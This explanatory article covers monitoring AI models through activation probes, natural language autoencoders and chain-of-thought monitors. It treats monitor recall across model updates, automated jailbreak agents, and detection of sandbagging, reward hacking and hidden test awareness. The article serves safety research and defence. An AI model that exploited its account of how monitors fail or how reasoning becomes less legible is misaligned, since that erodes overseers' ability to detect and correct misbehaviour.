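People then respond, with the aim of stepping in before an incident grows.

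If each layer receives only what the one before it flags, the share of real incidents that reaches a person is the product of the layers' recalls:

R = r₀ × r₁ × r₂ × r₃.

If four layers each passed on 95% of the incidents they received, together they would pass on 81%. If a model update cut the probes' recall to 60%, the total would fall to 51%, even with the later layers unchanged. A company can find such losses only by examining activity that the probes didn't flag. OpenAI's audits of internal traffic can do this, and they have an advantage over tests on recorded incidents because the traffic comes from the models the company is using now.

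OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes monitoring as only one of several defences, alongside alignment training, sandboxes that confine models during research, and safeguards that block dangerous output. A missed alarm does the least harm when one of these other defences still works.

OpenAI also uses monitoring during training and deployment to measure how well aligned a model is, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. A change in the monitor's recall can then look like a change in the model. Suppose two successive models each misbehave in 100 sessions out of a million, and the monitor catches 80 of these on the old model and 40 on the new one. Misbehaviour appears to have halved. An evaluator can distinguish this from real progress only by measuring the monitor's recall on both models.

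OpenAI also aims to monitor agents without giving them a reason to hide or evade. According to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the company tries to avoid applying "strong optimization pressure" directly to written reasoning, so that the reasoning stays informative. The same argument applies to activations, because penalizing a model based on a probe's score can make the probe less reliable. But OpenAI's wording allows weak or indirect pressure, such as engineers changing the training after reading a monitor's findings.

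### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only the property its designers chose. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders instead describe an activation in words, so a reader may notice something nobody had thought to look for.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds the tool from two copies of the monitored model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an activation ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make ĥ as close as possible to h. If h encodes the user's occupation, a description that mentions it helps the reconstructor match h, so training favours such details without labels.

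This training does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle settle on phrases that help the reconstructor but mislead a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions grew more informative during training on three Claude models, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Before the release of Opus 4.6, auditors used the tool to find cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in its output, and they corroborated the findings with other methods. A wrong description wastes some of an investigator's time in such an audit, but an automatic alarm may act on one before anyone checks it.

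The tool also needs far more computing than a probe. Since the verbalizer starts as a copy of the monitored model, generating a 100-token description takes roughly as much computing as generating 100 tokens of the model's own output. Describing every token of a conversation would multiply the computing needed to serve it about a hundredfold, so an operator has to choose which activations to translate.

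Like a probe, each verbalizer is trained to read the activations of one model. After an update, developers can check it without labels by measuring the distance between h and ĥ. If that distance has grown, the descriptions have probably become less reliable. A small distance is weaker evidence that they are still reliable, for the same reason that a well-fitting map between two models did not guarantee a working probe.

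Anthropic has moved tools that translate activations into text beyond audits. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that this approach is proving workable and that the tools now form the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but judges the tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### What happens when a new model ships?

Developers have published much more about how their monitors perform on one model than about what they do when that model changes. Cunningham and colleagues ran their design experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, but the production system monitors Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic must therefore have either trained a new probe or reused the old one. The study's main text includes neither this detail nor a procedure for the next model change. When Kramár and colleagues acknowledge the Gemini deployments, they likewise give no model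 versions or schedule for retesting the probes.

Alfano and colleagues' method suggests how a company could prepare for a successor model. They store their training sessions as text, divided into more than a million labelled chunks, and run that text through Beam to get the activations. Some of the sessions came from models other than Beam. Reflection could therefore use the same text to refit its probe on a new model, although the sessions would be off-policy for that model.

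Fresh examples are also becoming easier to produce. Reflection's automated attacker is an agent that can send messages, alter the results of software tools and go back to an earlier point in a conversation. With 256 queries per goal, it got Beam to carry out 84% of 100 harmful goals, compared with 54% for PAIR, an older automated method. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic reports that in October 2026 it met a similar goal of finding attacks on its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. A developer with such a system could attack each new combination of model and monitor before release instead of waiting months for outside testers.

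OpenAI has publicly committed to repeatedly testing how well monitors can use a model's written reasoning, rather than its internal activations. The company will report the results in future system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, for as long as it relies on this kind of monitoring. It has also added results for several older models, including GPT-5 and o3.

Some of the tests in this work compare 30 runs of a problem with an added incentive to misbehave and 30 runs without it, to check whether the monitor detects the misbehaviour that the incentive causes. During one large training run, a monitor seemed to get worse at detecting deliberate underperformance because the incentive had almost stopped working, and most of the supposed cases were ordinary wrong answers. The same problem would affect probes.

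Guan, Wang and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem belongs in the test, and the other 40% to score the monitor. A problem qualifies if the incentive raises the rate of misbehaviour by more than 1.96 standard errors. For example, with 18 runs with the incentive and 18 without, a problem would qualify if the model misbehaved in 6 runs with the incentive and 1 without, but not if it misbehaved in 5 and 1. They report no result if fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, which was the case from about step 600 of the training run. Similarly, if a newer model deceives less often, a developer could have too few real cases to tell whether a deception probe still works.

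### Relying on them as written reasoning says less

For now, a model's written reasoning is a main source of evidence about what it is doing. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues called monitoring this reasoning an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. The company was already using it to catch reward hacking and other misbehaviour. This monitoring doesn't require access to activations, and a reviewer can read the passage that caused an alarm.

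Newer models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, text monitors will have to rely more on actions alone, while probes may still detect the relevant information in the activations. Lindsey concludes that developing, testing and deploying activation monitors has become more urgent.

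Research teams have already changed their plans accordingly. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work, but now focuses on research that could help with safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), and now measures its progress by results on practical problems.

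The need for these monitors is a good reason to build and test more of them, but it doesn't make them more accurate. They may also become harder to check, because researchers will have fewer examples in which a model writes down a plan to deceive. A developer could then rely more on a probe with less evidence of its recall. As a precaution, developers could collect those examples while models still produce them, and test probes against written reasoning on tasks where it remains informative. They would still need to repeat the tests on each successor model, since a probe that detects one model's stated plans may not detect another model's unstated ones.
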